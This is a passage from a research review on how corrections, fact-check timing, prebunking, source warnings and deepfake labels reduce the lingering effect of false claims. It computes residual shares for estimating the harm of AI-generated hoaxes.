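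Only the dog claim had a statistically significant leftover effect, so Mickelberg and colleagues conclude that participants fully discounted the tree and affair claims. The tree results support this conclusion. For the affair, the share of the lost likability that remained was almost the same as for the dog, but the original effect was only half as large, which made the leftover too small to distinguish from zero. Mickelberg and colleagues' tests could not rule out a more than negligible leftover effect in the tree and affair experiments. The average leftover effect across all three experiments was small and not significant.

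The results give mixed support to the idea that a falsehood keeps some of its effect when retracting it leaves a gap in the story. Mickelberg and colleagues had added a related detail to each story to create such a gap. Without the kick, nothing explains the head injury for which John took his dog to the vet, and part of that claim's effect survived. Retracting the felling also left the disappearance of the neighbours' tree unexplained, but none of that claim's effect survived.

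Cohen and colleagues may have found a clearer effect because their participants each rated both accused and unaccused candidates, which makes small differences easier to detect than when each person judges only John. Another possible reason is that they were judging politicians, of whom many people expect the worst. In earlier research, Mickelberg and colleagues similarly found that a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to lower opinions of a patient after a clear retraction.

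### How the share changes over days and weeks

In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment, the effect of a refuted accusation fell from 0.50 standard deviations straight after the posts to 0.27 after about half an hour. It was still 0.27 two days later.

Longer experiments suggest that echoes may not last much beyond that. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people in two experiments. In the first, participants saw fact-checks of real claims about American politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, and rated the claims immediately and two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the change disappeared within two weeks. The researchers found no durable belief echoes.

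The second experiment fact-checked two misleading claims, that Donald Trump would cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and that Kamala Harris supported defunding the police. It varied the time between the fact-check and the later measurement. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect of the fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days, but participants who were reminded to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate held on to the correction for up to two weeks. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) explains that people stop thinking of the correction but do not forget it. This fits the retrieval account, since the reminders worked without repeating the facts.

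These findings weaken the case for echoes but do not directly contradict Thorson. An echo could last for days but disappear within two weeks. Most Americans also had an existing opinion of Trump or Harris, which one false claim is unlikely to change for long, whereas participants may know little about a fictional candidate beyond the accusation. A false accusation against someone the public has never heard of might do more lasting damage than one against a president, though none of these studies compared the two.

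When the effect of a fact-check fades, belief in the falsehood can recover. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* reports a similar pattern for claims about the pandemic. The researchers thought the volume of other news might have overwhelmed the fact-checks.

A message can even become more persuasive with time. Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* pooled experiments in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source. In some conditions, people were more persuaded later than at first. The increase was larger when both the message and the reason to discount it had a strong initial impact, and when the reason came after the message. A vivid AI-generated video followed by a prominent denial fits these conditions well, although the experiments tested persuasive messages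 rather than fakes.

The residual share can rise even when no one becomes more afraid. In the water case, the share could be higher two weeks later either because the correction has faded or because the original fear has.

| Average fear of the water | Same day | Two weeks later, if the correction fades | Two weeks later, if the fear fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the video | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saw only the video | 7 | 7 | 4 |
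| Saw the video and the text | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fear left by the video after correction | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Residual share | 20% | 60% | 50% |

In both futures the gap between corrected and uncorrected residents shrinks, so a researcher who followed only those two groups would report that the correction had faded. In the first, corrected residents have become more afraid. In the second, the correction has done lasting good, and the share rises only because uncorrected residents have calmed down on their own. A harm estimate should therefore use the amount of fear that remains on a particular day, and should not apply a share from one day to another.

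The experiments support assuming that close to none of a false claim's effect remains after a clear retraction if the claim is isolated and about a stranger. If the claim explains a frightening event and the correction offers no other explanation, 40% to 50% is a reasonable starting value for the share that remains. The share is probably also above zero for accusations that match an existing suspicion, but the studies by Thorson and by Cohen and colleagues show only that some effect remains, not what share.

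The right day to measure harm depends on when people can act on the falsehood. Cohen and colleagues still found an effect on simulated votes after two days, so an accusation made just before an election could lose a candidate votes even if it were quickly refuted. If the accusation came out in spring and the vote were in autumn, voters' dislike of the candidate might well have faded, but they might also have forgotten that the accusation was false. A campaign that expected the accusation to resurface would have reason to remind voters of the facts shortly before the vote.

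## When the correction comes: headline tags and advance warnings

In the warehouse fire experiments, the retraction always followed the false claim. A platform can also tag a post while people are reading it, and a public body can warn people before a falsehood appears. Psychologists have compared these timings mostly by changing the order in which people see the falsehood and the correction. A harm estimate also has to account for corrections that arrive hours or days late, and we learn little about the effect of that delay from changing the order.

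### "True" and "false" tags on headlines

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 participants in total. Each participant read 36 headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Half were true headlines from mainstream news outlets, and the rest were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had exposed.

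Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag on a separate screen just before each headline, some saw it next to the headline, and some saw it on a separate screen just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again, without tags.

| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with the control group | Change in belief in the false headlines (scale of 1 to 4) |
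|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second | +0.04 (not significant) |
| During reading | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 |
| After reading | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 |

The percentages are relative. If the control group misjudged 12 of the 36 headlines, people who saw the tags afterwards would misjudge about 9.

Tags shown after reading did best overall, but mainly because of the true headlines. People were much more willing to believe a true headline a week later if a tag had confirmed it after they read it. For the false headlines, the difference between −0.08 and −0.12 was not statistically significant. The 25.3% is therefore not a measure of how much a late tag weakens belief in a falsehood, which matters when estimating the harm of a hoax.

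Brashier and colleagues explain the advantage of late tags as an effect of feedback. People who judge a headline and then see a tag learn whether they were right. Earlier research on learning found that people remember such feedback well, especially when they were confident and wrong, or when a hesitant guess turned out to be right. A tag that comes first can't surprise people in this way, and they may ignore the headline and so never store it in memory as false.

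Brashier and colleagues favour the view that corrected claims linger because people store both the claim and its correction, and the correction fades. The result counts against the alternative that people simply refuse to revise their beliefs. If that were the reason, the early tag should have worked best, because someone who knows from the start that a headline is false has nothing to revise.

They also list reasons why tags might work differently on a real platform. Their participants had to judge every headline, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may not form a judgement for a later tag to correct. On the other hand, "false" tags would be rarer in a real feed, which would make them more surprising and easier to remember. Tagging only some of the false posts may also lead readers to assume that the untagged ones are accurate.

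In the experiments, the tags before and after reading came only seconds apart. The late tag is like a text message that reaches each resident as the water video ends, but the water company's text came at eleven. The experiments therefore don't measure the harm from a three-hour wait. Brashier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a longer gap might even help, since people sometimes learn better from delayed feedback than from immediate feedback.

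Everyone in the tag groups saw every tag, so the correction reach was 100%. Everyone had also seen the headlines in the first session, so the experiments measured a correction effect but cannot be used to calculate a residual share.

### Waiting minutes, days or a week

Professional fact-checks usually come much later than these tags did. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) compared when each political rumour peaked on X with when its first fact-check was published. The median fact-check came three days after the peak, by which time 79% of the posts were already up. This figure excludes rumours that nobody fact-checked.

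Few experiments have varied the delay before a correction. *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions* (Garrett and Weeks, 2013) varied it by about three minutes. In the study, 574 Americans read an accurate article about electronic health records and then a blog post full of errors, such as a claim that employers and government officials could freely read anyone's records. One group saw the errors marked in red, with a fact-check below the post. Another spent three minutes comparing pictures before reading the same fact-check. A control group saw no correction until the study was over.

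The immediate correction worked slightly better overall, but only because of people already inclined to reject the claims. People whose attitudes the blog post supported distrusted the source more when the correction came with the post, and their beliefs ended up much like those of people who saw no correction.

Garrett and Weeks's result seems to conflict with the headline experiments, in which a tag worked better after reading than during it. But Garrett and Weeks measured beliefs in the same session, while Brashier and colleagues waited a week. An immediate correction could work better at first and lose that advantage later. A full fact-check also gives people more to argue with than a one-word tag does.

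The most useful evidence on longer waits comes from *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020). Participants read a news story with a mistaken detail and saw the correction either minutes or two days later. The study found no evidence that the delay made the correction less effective. Over the two days after the correction, belief in the mistaken detail rose again, even though participants still remembered the correction. Other researchers have found that the effect of fact-checks fades in the same way.

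Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, extended the wait to a week. Eighty-six students in China read short stories and saw a correction at once, a day later or a week later. When the correction offered another explanation for the events, students who had waited a week relied more on the false detail in their reasoning than students in the other two groups. When the correction came from an authoritative source, students who had waited a week relied on the false detail more than those who had waited a day, but not significantly more than those who saw the correction at once.

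The result is suggestive at best. Each group had about 30 students, and Jia had no control group that never read the false detail, so we don't know how much influence remained. Students who waited a week may also have forgotten more of the story, and people who forget details tend to rely on what sounds plausible.

*The continued influence effect* (Miller, Wissman and Peterson, 2021) varied the time between the retraction and the final test, so it measured how long a correction lasts. Jia cites it as a second study showing that a two-day wait does no harm, but it did not test how late a correction can come.

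Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled analysis found that corrections worked less well after a time lag, which conflicts with Rich and Zaragoza's result. But the pooled studies differ in more than the lag, whereas Rich and Zaragoza varied the delay within the same experiments, so their result deserves more weight for waits of up to two days. It does not prove that such waits are harmless, and nobody has good evidence for waits of a week or more. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) still lists as open questions when a correction works best and when it would only draw attention to the claim.

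A harm estimate can therefore use a residual share measured minutes after a falsehood as a reasonable approximation of one measured after a day or two. The correction delay still matters a great deal, because people may act on the claim before they see the correction.

### Refuting a claim before people meet it

If the council learned of the water hoax a week early, it could use the most specific form of prebunking by telling residents that a video was about to claim their water was poisonous and explaining why the claim was false.

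In *Timing Matters* (2026), Lorko, Čavojová and colleagues compared such advance refutations with later ones in one laboratory experiment and three online experiments, with 3,066 participants in total. The statements they tested were about the Russo-Ukrainian war and, in one experiment, about politics, climate and health. Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues, from the same team, describe two of the experiments in a Slovak commentary. The first measured how much a representative sample of 655 Slovaks trusted disinformation about the war, taken from disinformation websites, two weeks after it was refuted.

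| Group | First session | Trust in the disinformation two weeks later, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking | Rated the claims, then read the refutation | 6.1 percentage points lower |
| Prebunking, claims straight afterwards | Read the refutation, then rated the claims | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Prebunking, claims two weeks afterwards | Read the refutation only | No effect |

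An advance refutation helped only if people saw the claim immediately afterwards. Results were similar in the second experiment, which had 1,266 participants. After the researchers controlled for differences between participants, both debunking and prebunking with an immediate rating worked only for health claims, lowering trust by 8.3 and 5.9 points respectively. Priesol and colleagues suggest that trust in health claims had more room to fall because it was higher to begin with.

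Other experiments also found that the effect of an advance refutation fades. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, researchers gave some people fact-checks of false claims they had not seen. Immediately afterward, they rated the claims 2.37 on average, compared with 4.29 among people who had seen neither the claims nor the fact-checks. At a later test their average was 3.99, no longer significantly different from 4.29. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections given to people who had not seen the misinformation also had no significant effect after a week.

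These two sets of results are limited evidence about prebunking, because the participants never went on to see the falsehood as a hoaxer would present it. They do ease the earlier worry that a denial might plant the false idea in people who missed the original, because belief did not rise.

*One Dose Is Not Enough* tested an order of events closer to that of a real campaign. Social media users saw World Health Organization infographics that refuted myths about COVID-19. The infographics made people less likely to believe or share the myths, but the benefit was short-lived if misinformation soon followed. A second infographic maintained the benefit but did not increase it. Slovak participants who saw a claim straight after its refutation fared better, perhaps because the claim was presented as a statement to judge.

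Debunking also left the Slovak participants somewhat more sceptical of true statements, while prebunking did not. Prague University of Economics and Business' *What Really Works Against Disinformation*, a report on the same research, adds that the corrections did not backfire. In the headline experiments, participants became less sceptical of true headlines, but those headlines carried tags confirming them. A company that denies a fake without saying which of its own messages are real may therefore make people warier of its real messages as well as the fake.

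### Warning people about AI-written text

Few hoaxes can be predicted a week ahead, so it is more realistic to warn people about the source, for example with a notice that AI systems produce false information. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by Spearing and colleagues, tested such warnings in two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults.

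In the first experiment, participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The article appeared under the name of either ChatGPT or a human author, while a control group read an unrelated article about a retired radio host. Before reading the article, some of those who saw ChatGPT's name read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and make false claims. Others saw only ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", after the article. Another group read a passage praising AI. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about their trust in AI-generated information.

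The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information, but the article swayed warned readers almost as much as unwarned ones. Neither the disclaimer nor the praise changed either measure significantly.

For the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues had ChatGPT invent evidence, including fake experts, statistics and quotations. They built a new article around the seven most persuasive arguments and wrote a longer warning about how AI tools fabricate research and how people with hidden motives can use them. In a 77-word correction, they wrote that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and they summarised the criticisms of the theory. Some participants read the warning before the article, some the correction after it, and some both.

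About 57% of the article's influence survived the correction, as calculated from the published test statistics. When two groups are about the same size, the square root of the *F* statistic comparing them is proportional to the gap between their averages. *F* was 37.51 for the comparison between unwarned readers of the AI article and the control group, and 12.05 for the comparison between corrected readers and the control group. The surviving share is √12.05 ÷ √37.51, or about 0.57.

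| Second experiment | Share of the article's influence that remained | Significantly different from the control group? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 70% | Yes |
| Correction only | 57% | Yes |
| Warning and correction | 24% | No |

The correction significantly reduced the article's influence, but the warning did not. Only the combination left no detectable difference between readers and the control group. Spearing and colleagues describe this as eliminating the influence, though the best estimate is that about a quarter remained, and their test of whether nothing remained was inconclusive.

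The warning and correction groups also did not differ significantly, so a larger experiment might find that the longer warning has some effect on its own. The first experiment gives less reason to expect this, since by the same calculation the shorter warning left 89% of the influence in place.

The 57% may not apply to other corrections, because this one did not answer each of the article's arguments and more detailed corrections tend to work better. The correction also presented the case against trickle-down economics, so some readers may have changed their views because the criticisms persuaded them rather than because they had rejected the false evidence.

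People who trusted AI less still relied on an article they knew an AI had written. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little about economics to find the flaws, so their suspicion did not help them until the correction pointed the flaws out. That would explain why the warning and correction together worked better than the correction alone. Readers may also have felt sure that they would notice a false argument.

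Attacking a source's credibility has worked better after the fact. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) used invented news events and found that people relied less on a claim after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. That information gives people a specific reason to doubt the claim, whereas a warning that "AI sometimes makes things up" applies equally to the true things AI writes. Spearing and colleagues did not test how their warning affected belief in accurate AI-written text.

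### Teaching people how manipulation works

Another form of prebunking teaches people to recognize techniques that falsehoods have in common, such as fake experts or appeals to fear. Its main advantage is that it can be used without knowing what the next hoax will be.

The evidence for advance warnings is mixed. Individual trials have found that short games and videos help people resist misinformation. But a reanalysis of the game studies found that players became more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. In another trial, teaching people about emotional manipulation helped only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A later pooled analysis found that training people to spot manipulation techniques does help them tell true from false.

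Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* makes the strongest claim from the field. Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, used humorous videos and local influencers to teach Ukrainians to spot three manipulation techniques during the war. It says the campaign had the largest effects ever recorded for prebunking outside a laboratory. This is Moonshot's account of its own campaign, and the effects it describes are on people's ability to spot techniques, which is not the same as resisting a particular lie.

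Results vary by topic when researchers compare prebunking and debunking directly. Prebunking has done better against conspiracy theories about vaccines, and debunking against false claims about climate change. Walter and Murphy found in a pooled analysis that rebuttals after a falsehood worked better than forewarnings. Researchers led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that both approaches worked and that debunking worked slightly better, according to the Global Plant Council's *Misinformation and disinformation*. The researchers thought people may find general advice about misleading tactics less relevant and more manipulative than concrete evidence.

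The most direct test against AI-generated falsehoods is *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026). Guo, Ye and colleagues used AI to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories, and recorded which ones tend to occur together. The resulting briefing taught people these patterns, had them practise on three claims and reminded them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false.

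Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to this briefing, to one of three partial or alternative versions, or to none. Each person then rated how believable 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false claims were, on a scale of 1 to 7. The main outcome was the gap between the average ratings for true and false claims.

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics that participants said they knew little about, and by 0.04 points for claims on familiar topics. Belief in true claims was almost identical across all five groups, so the briefing did not make people more cynical about them.

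The gain on unfamiliar claims is encouraging, since most people have never heard of the subject of a new hoax. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have affected their answers. Fewer people finished the strategy lessons than the other versions (85% against 92%), so those who did may have been more motivated than average. They judged the claims soon after the lesson, and nobody has measured how long the gain lasts. In a test with only simulated readers, Guo and colleagues found that the same knowledge can make AI-written falsehoods more convincing, although briefing the readers more than offset this.

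### What to assume about an audience warned in advance

A threat model may assume the public has been prepared in some way, such as by election officials' warnings about fake audio or a platform's labels on AI-generated posts. An evaluator then has to decide how much to lower the harm estimate.

For people who have received only a general warning about AI, or a disclaimer, the safest assumption is that it does not reduce the harm. The two warnings that Spearing and colleagues tested left 89% and 70% of the article's influence in place, and neither reduction was significant. An evaluator who wants a range could assume that a falsehood has 70% to 100% of its usual effect on warned people. Even at 70%, most of the harm before the correction still occurs.

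An advance refutation of the exact claim deserves more credit if the falsehood follows at once, and very little if it follows two weeks later. It is therefore useful only for rumours whose timing is predictable. Officials who expect a false story about polling hours on election day can refute it that morning, but the water company did not know what rumour to expect.

Technique lessons might justify a small deduction from the harm estimate for hoaxes on unfamiliar subjects, among people who recently finished a lesson. Few people in a real audience will have taken one recently, so omitting the deduction would change the estimate little.

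Warnings reduce estimated harm most among people who later see a correction. In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, the residual share was 57% after a correction alone and 24% after a warning and a correction. If 60% of the corrected residents in the water case had also taken in the council's warning, and the same figures held, their average residual share would be 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 57%, or about 37%. These figures rest on only one experiment about one economic theory, so an evaluator should also run the estimate assuming the warning had no benefit.

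Simulated audiences are a poor way to fill these gaps. When Guo and colleagues gave their full briefing to GPT-4o-mini playing American adults, the briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 1.29 points, more than five times the average gain among real people. A developer that tested its model's propaganda on simulated users briefed this way could conclude that warnings protect the public far better than they do. GPT-4o-mini is now old, and a newer model might imitate people more faithfully, but a developer would need data from real people to know.

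Nearly all of these experiments used written claims. A warning may be less effective against a video, where people can see and hear someone apparently saying the words.

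## A confession video that viewers were told was fake

A video confession is a hard test for any warning, because viewers watch someone admit to the wrongdoing. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made fake confessions, told some viewers beforehand that the video was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), and measured how guilty those viewers still thought the speaker was. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and published their hypotheses and methods for each before collecting any data (preregistration).

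### The bribe video

The first two experiments took place in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Participants read a brief introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. They then watched a 60-second video in which Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky made three versions:

- *Real.* An actor plays Carter.
- *Deepfake.* The script is the same, but software has replaced the actor's face with another actor's.
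- *Control.* This is the real video with the noise of a slot machine added, which drowns out the incriminating words.

The control version makes it possible to calculate a residual share. The earlier deepfake studies that Clark and Lewandowsky review had no control group and only compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't.

Some participants saw no warning before the video. Others saw a general warning, which asked them to be aware that deepfake videos exist. A third group saw a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Both warnings came with a short explanation of deepfakes. The specific warning is closest to labelling because it appeared just before the video started, as a platform's notice might.

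After watching the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained their rating in their own words. The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. Participants also rated whether the video was a deepfake.

The third experiment, run in Britain in 2024, used a video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating a burger. Clark and Lewandowsky generated the deepfake from scratch with AI, using three minutes of footage of an actor telling an unrelated story. This experiment had no control version.

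### How much of the effect survived the warning

The first experiment had only two groups. People who saw the deepfake after a specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, so the video still influenced them. Only the second experiment had all the groups needed to calculate a residual share.

| Group in the second experiment | People | Average guilt rating (−3 to +3) | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
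|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% |

The calculation is the same as for fear of the tap water:

original effect = 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43

effect left after the specific warning = 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91

residual share = 0.91 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 37%

The residual share is different when calculated using the last column, which shows how many people rated Carter guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason. It is then (47.1 − 10.4) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4), or about 48%.

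The two figures differ because a viewer who moves from "definitely guilty" to "maybe guilty" drops from 3 to 1 on the rating scale but is counted the same way in the headcount. Which figure belongs in a harm estimate depends on the harm. If a faint suspicion is enough to make someone vote for another candidate, the headcount is the better measure. If only people who are sure of Carter's guilt would act on it, even 37% may be too high.

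A third measure would have made the warning look far more successful. Of the 34 people who saw the specific warning, 28 thought the video was a deepfake.

All of these figures are rough, because the groups had only 34 to 48 people. Based on the published test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the leftover effect on the rating scale is 0.2 to 1.6 points. The leftover share could therefore be anything from about 9% to 66%, even if the original effect of 2.43 is exactly right. In the headcount, if one person in the group with the specific warning changed their mind, the 48% would move by about four points.

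The burger video allows a rough check. After a specific warning, 56.0% of viewers judged Palmer guilty because of the deepfake, compared with 87.5% of those who saw no warning. If nobody would have suspected Palmer without the video, the residual share is 56.0 ÷ 87.5, or 64%. If some people would have suspected Palmer anyway, the share is lower.

### Viewers who accepted that the video was fake

The obvious explanation for these results is that some people didn't believe the warning. To check this, Clark and Lewandowsky looked only at viewers who had been warned and said afterwards that the video was a deepfake.

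In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group, and 28 of them still judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed. In the second experiment, 47 people accepted either the general or the specific warning. Their average rating was 0.43. This was 0.72 higher than the control group's average, a difference about 30% as large as the original effect. In the third experiment, half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still thought Palmer was guilty because of the video.

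These comparisons are weaker than the main ones. Participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or not, but they chose whether to accept it, and people who accept warnings may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the pattern is the same in all three experiments, and disbelief in the warning can't explain it.

Participants in the first experiment also judged whether Carter was fit to hold a public position. Those who saw the warning and the deepfake leaned clearly towards "no" (1.45 on the same scale, reversed so that higher means less suitable), while the control group hardly leaned either way (0.13). This question is closer to a vote or a hiring decision than the one about the bribe.

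Viewers who accepted that the video was fake often relied more on what they saw than on the warning. Of the 28 who accepted this after the specific warning in the second experiment, 20 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 12 mentioned the warning. AI video has improved since these experiments, so if people accept a label mainly when they can see a flaw, labels on better fakes may convince fewer of them.

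### What could have inflated the result

The most serious objection is that Carter doesn't exist. Participants had to imagine Carter as a real official who was the victim of a fake video, inside a made-up story, and some may have just judged the character they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. They reply that people judge film characters guilty of what they do on screen, and that none of the participants' written explanations showed confusion about the set-up.

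I think the comparison with films supports the objection. A film audience is right to treat what happens on screen as true within the story. But the warning told participants that the confession was false within the story, so anyone who watched it like a film had misunderstood the task and would have called Carter guilty for that reason. The written explanations are a better answer to the objection, although people who misread a task don't usually say so.

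The attention check is a smaller problem. In the first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who couldn't recall where Carter said the money was, a detail from the last seconds of the video. Someone who stopped listening after learning that the video was fake would have failed that check. In ordinary life, the label works best for such people, so excluding them may have made the residual share look larger than it is.

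The results have two other limits. The warning came before the video, whereas the victim of a hoax usually denies it after people have watched it. Participants also answered right away, so the experiments did not measure effects a day or a week later.

### A larger test with a witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that addresses some of these objections. It reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, and excludes nobody from the analysis. Clark and Lewandowsky worked on both studies, so the follow-up is not an independent test.

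Participants read a 399-word briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. It included statements from a witness who saw a white car speed away, from the victim's family, and from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the roads. The control group then answered the questions without watching a video. Everyone else watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed to have seen Whittaker driving the car. Half of them first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

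The warning lowered guilt ratings in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought Whittaker much more likely to be guilty than the control group did. The published test statistics imply that between 55% and 60% of the video's effect remained despite the warning in the first experiment.

Spearing and colleagues also tested whether a warning works better when the speaker in the video seems less trustworthy. In the first experiment they gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British listeners to trust the Indian accent less. Participants instead found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, perhaps because people notice the oddities of an AI voice more easily in a familiar accent.

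In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman as either a respected local doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's guilt rating was above the control group's, calculated from the test statistics.

| Introduction to the witness | No warning | Warning | Share of the effect that survived the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
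| Respected doctor | 2.2 | 1.4 | About two thirds |
| Publicity seeker with fraud convictions | 1.3 | 1.0 | Nearly four fifths |

Discrediting the witness reduced the effect more than the warning did, and the warning added less once the witness was already suspect. Together they cut the effect by about half. With AI-written text, by contrast, a warning about the source made a later correction more effective.

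These shares are all higher than the 37% for the bribe video, though only the figure for the publicity seeker lies clearly outside the bribe video's wide margin of error. The warning was also slightly softer, with the wording "likely to be false". The accusation also supplied a detail missing from the briefing, who was driving, and people find claims of this kind hardest to give up. For a video that accuses someone of a particular act, half to two thirds is a better starting value than 37% because it comes from much larger groups. It may still be too high if the fictional setting made people more willing to go along with the story.

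The estimate may also be too low because participants had to look at the warning for five seconds with nothing else on the screen, while labels on real platforms are easy to miss. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but for deepfakes in general it relies on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that it is artificial. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to what they produce. A hoaxer has good reason to ignore the duty to disclose, and these experiments suggest that much of an accusation's effect remains even when the video is labelled.

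### Corrections that come after the fake

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of using a fictional official, and some put the correction after the video. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, is the most relevant because it also followed people over several days. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

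Hameleers and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Participants answered questions on the first day, two days later and three days after that. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to deliver an extreme speech against immigrants. Immediately after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point. Others read general advice beforehand about spotting fabricated news.

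Most viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, which isn't surprising given how unlike either politician the words were. Viewers still thought less of the politician afterwards, especially the politician's own supporters, whose opinions had more room to fall than those of people who already disliked Pelosi or Buma. The fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. The general advice had almost no effect.

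If harm had been estimated from belief, the correction would have looked successful, but the residual share for reputation was close to 100% on the day itself. This is probably because the fact-check told people something they had already guessed. If the video did its damage without being believed, a better argument that it was false would not have reduced it.

By the last survey, five days after the first, most of the damage was gone. This fits the experiments on fact-checks of real claims about American politicians, which found no lasting echoes after two weeks. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the 100% still holds on a later day. But participants saw the videos in isolation, whereas opponents in an actual campaign could keep showing the clip. American participants who saw it twice thought even less of Pelosi than those who saw it once, although the second viewing did not make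 the claims more believable.

Not every study has found that reputations stay damaged after a correction. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake videos on 2,085 participants. The videos suggested a politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. They substantially harmed attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, whether the forger had used AI or ordinary editing. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

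It's unclear why the two results differ, but the type of accusation may matter. A fact-check can flatly deny a bribe or an affair, and a reader who accepts the denial has no obvious reason left to think badly of the politician. An extremist speech by Pelosi may have worked differently, by linking a familiar face with an ugly event, and no fact-check addresses that link. But the confession to a bribe was also a flat factual claim, and people who accepted that it was fake still relied on it. An evaluator choosing a same-day value for damage to a politician's reputation should therefore run the estimate with both a low share and a high one.

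In Dan's study, text-only versions of the same scandals did no substantial harm, which suggests that video may be more harmful than text. An Irish experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* used invented stories about politicians such as Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister. In that experiment, by contrast, homemade deepfakes may have misled people no more than plain text did.

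For still images, a correction seems to work about equally well however convincing the picture is. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true ones with real photographs, about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange events. Participants believed a false headline more when its picture looked realistic or seemed to prove the story. They then saw every headline again, without the picture, marked true or false. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the picture's realism no longer made a detectable difference.

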